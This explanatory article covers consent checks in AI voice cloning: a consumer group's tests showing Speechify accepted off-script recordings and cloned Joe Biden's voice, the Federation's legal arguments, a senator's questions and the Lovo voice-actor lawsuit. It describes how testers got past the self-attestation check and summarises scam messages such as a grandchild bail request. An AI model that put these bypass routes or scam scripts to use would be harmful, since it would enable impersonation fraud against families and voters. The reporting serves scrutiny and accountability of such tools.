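The testers opened free and paid accounts for Speechify's reading app and for Speechify Studio, its voiceover product. They tried to clone the voices of a public figure and a private individual, and typed in messages from known scams. The Consumer Federation of America doesn't say how many attempts the testers made or mention any that failed, so the test shows what Speechify allowed but not how often such attempts succeed.

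Speechify Studio told users to read a script aloud but accepted the testers' recording of different words. The testers could also have skipped the script by uploading a file, and Speechify needs only 5 to 60 seconds of audio. The council's clip of the aunt would therefore have worked either way.

They chose Joe Biden as the public figure and cloned his voice from one of his speeches. They had the clone repeat the message of a January 2024 robocall in which a fake Biden told New Hampshire voters to stay away from the presidential primary. Speechify's declaration about political figures evidently did not stop them. A technical block was possible, because ElevenLabs, whose software had produced the original fake, already had one.

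The Federation printed four of the scam messages. In one, a delivery company asks for $1.45 in unpaid postage, and in another a boss asks for five $100 gift cards. In the third, a caller from the tax authority threatens criminal charges. In the longest, which closely resembles the nephew's call, a grandchild under arrest asks for $5,000 for bail. Speechify's stock voices and the clones read all four without a warning, and the testers said Studio read the scam scripts in a "breathless, panicked voice". A filter might also block a screenwriter's similar scene, but it would have given Speechify a second chance to catch someone whose declaration was false.

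The Federation also complains that anyone can open an account with a made-up name and an email address, leaving no trail to a real person. But by its own account, Studio's free plan excludes cloning and the cheapest plan that includes it costs $19 a month, billed annually, so a customer who pays by card leaves a name. Elsewhere in the complaint, the Federation says the restriction is on using clones, and reports that a clone made in Studio also worked in the free reading app. It is unclear whether someone could make a clone without paying.

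Speechify supplied one voice itself, so users didn't have to declare anything to use it. In a 2022 blog post, the company promoted a "Barack Obama voice simulator" for pranks and entertainment, though the app labelled the voice only "Mr. President". In the same post, Speechify acknowledged that people use public figures' voices for deepfakes, and it left responsible use to the customer. The Federation found no sign that Obama had agreed, but he may have, and Speechify does license some celebrity voices, including Snoop Dogg's. If it had no licence for Obama's, it was selling the kind of voice that it made users promise not to upload.

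### Is an empty check illegal?

Section 5(a) of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. The Federation alleges that Speechify's script and box are both unfair and deceptive. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the allegation.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices. The Federation argues that anyone told to read a script aloud will assume the company checks the reading, and that a consent box also suggests some oversight. Customers then trust the service more than they should.

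A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefit to consumers or competition. This test fits the aunt's case better, because she isn't a customer and never saw the script. The Federation argues that she has no way to keep her voice out of Speechify, and that the company could afford a better check, such as a live confirmation from the speaker or an approval sent from the speaker's own account.

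Speechify could answer much of the deception charge by deleting the script and labelling the box as a promise it doesn't verify, but that would make the aunt no safer. Only the unfairness argument would push the company towards checking whether she agreed.

Speechify's best defence to the deception charge is probably that it never claimed to check consent. Users are familiar with tick boxes and know that when they tick one, they are the ones vouching. The script may only be meant to produce a good voice sample, like the mention of mountains and oceans in Descript's statement. The Federation quotes Speechify's instruction to read the script, but no promise from the company that reading it proves consent.

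The company could answer the unfairness charge by arguing that the harm comes from customers who lie to it and break its terms. The FTC has already vacated its order in one case about a tool that others might misuse. The FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) describes that case, which concerned an AI writing service that could generate fake customer reviews.

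The Federation answers that Speechify could foresee the lies, because it has known at least since the Consumer Reports test that self-attestation is inadequate. It also points to Speechify's advertising, which told customers that they could "clone anyone's voice in seconds" and suggested sampling a loved one's voice. A customer could follow the second suggestion and still ask the loved one first, but a company that advertises cloning "anyone" cannot easily claim that it relied on users to clone only people who had agreed.

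Speechify might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which keeps online services from being treated as the publisher of content that someone else provides. Speechify could argue that the nephew provided the content, since he chose the voice and wrote the words. The Federation replies that he supplied a short clip and some text, while Speechify's software produced the speech. It compares the case to *Lemmon v. Snap*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a claim over Snapchat's speed filter because the claim concerned the product's design. The comparison is reasonable for the missing consent check, because Speechify chose to omit it, regardless of what a user types.

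The Federation also cites newer state laws against digital forgery, with mixed success. Washington's, for instance, covers people who knowingly distribute a forged likeness to defraud, harass or serve another unlawful purpose, so it fits the nephew better than it fits Speechify.

Speechify is not known to have replied publicly, and no regulator is known to have acted. The argument about what Speechify knew could matter more under a proposed FTC rule that would make companies liable if they had reason to know that their products would be used for impersonation. Consumer Reports backed the proposal, and its *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice* announced a petition calling on the agency to hold cloning companies accountable.

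### The figures a senator asked for

Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Lovo, Speechify and other cloning companies on 16 April (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She described scam calls in her state's Merrimack County, where one resident paid $5,000, but did not link those calls to Lovo or Speechify.

Hassan asked each firm how many users it had detected trying to clone a voice without consent, how many attempts they had made, and how many of these it had caught before the clone was created and how many only afterwards. The split is a good test of self-attestation, which can't catch a liar beforehand. A company that relies on it alone should have no early catches to report, and the number it catches later will depend on people like the aunt finding out and complaining.

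Hassan also asked how many users the companies had banned for scams, and what percentage of unauthorised attempts to clone public figures they stopped. She asked about live recordings, unique scripts and watermarks, and whether users had to explain why they wanted a clone. An honest answer would at least tell the company about the film, but a dishonest nephew probably wouldn't mention the phone call.

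### When the company's own consent is in dispute

Six weeks after Hassan wrote to it, Lovo filed for bankruptcy. It was defending a lawsuit by two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, who say the company itself cloned their voices and sold the clones without permission. In *Opinion and Order* (2025), federal judge J. Paul Oetken set out their account, which he had to presume true at that stage.

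In May 2020, an anonymous customer on the freelance marketplace Fiverr paid Lehrman $1,200 to record scripts for "research purposes only". At Lehrman's request, the customer guaranteed that the recordings would not be used for anything else, and repeated this when he asked whether the scripts would be rearranged. Lovo's lawyers later identified the customer as a Lovo employee. In 2019, another Fiverr user had paid Sage $400 to record scripts, saying they were "test scripts for radio ads" and for internal use only. The actors allege that this user was Tom Lee, Lovo's co-founder.

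They discovered the clones after hearing what sounded like Lehrman narrating a podcast. Lovo was offering his voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". The company replied to their lawyers that its use was "fully permissioned", that sales were negligible and that it had removed both voices. The actors say the voices remained available.

The checks described so far would not have helped Lehrman, because he was present, read the scripts himself, and agreed to be recorded. His dispute with Lovo is over what he agreed to, which he had asked about twice before he delivered anything. The aunt would be in the same position if she had read a consent statement for the film and then heard her cloned voice asking her brother for money.

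On 10 July 2025, Oetken let the main state-law claims proceed: breach of contract, use of the actors' voices violating New York's civil rights law, and deceptive practices and false advertising under its consumer law. He also let Sage pursue a copyright claim over Lovo's use of her original recording. He dismissed the fraud claim and the federal trademark claims, and held that copyright does not protect a voice as such. He allowed the actors to rework their claim that Lovo infringed copyright by training its software on their recordings.

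In the consumer-law claim, users had to take Lovo's word, whereas in self-attestation Lovo takes theirs. Lovo had promised paying subscribers full commercial rights to whatever they generated. Oetken found it plausible that this promise misled them, because anyone who used the two voices commercially without the actors' written consent could be liable under New York law.

This gives the Federation's complaint against Speechify some support, since it shows that a cloning company can face a deception claim over rights it implied it had. But Lovo made an express promise in its terms, whereas the Federation has to argue that Speechify made a promise by displaying a script and a box.

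The actors filed a revised complaint on 31 July 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI litigation. Lovo again moved to dismiss the training claim. On 27 May 2026, Lovo filed for liquidation under Chapter 7 of US bankruptcy law, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). Oetken stayed the lawsuit the next day, less than three weeks before the court was due to hear the motion.

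Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). It is odd for a bankrupt company to own far more than it owes, but the estimate may have left out the actors' claim, which had no agreed value. Despite the estimated surplus, Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy* describes a "no-asset" case, in which creditors can expect little or nothing.

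No later step in the lawsuit is known, and the stay leaves undecided whether Lovo had the actors' consent. Lovo's notice does not cover what will happen to the voice samples and clones it holds.
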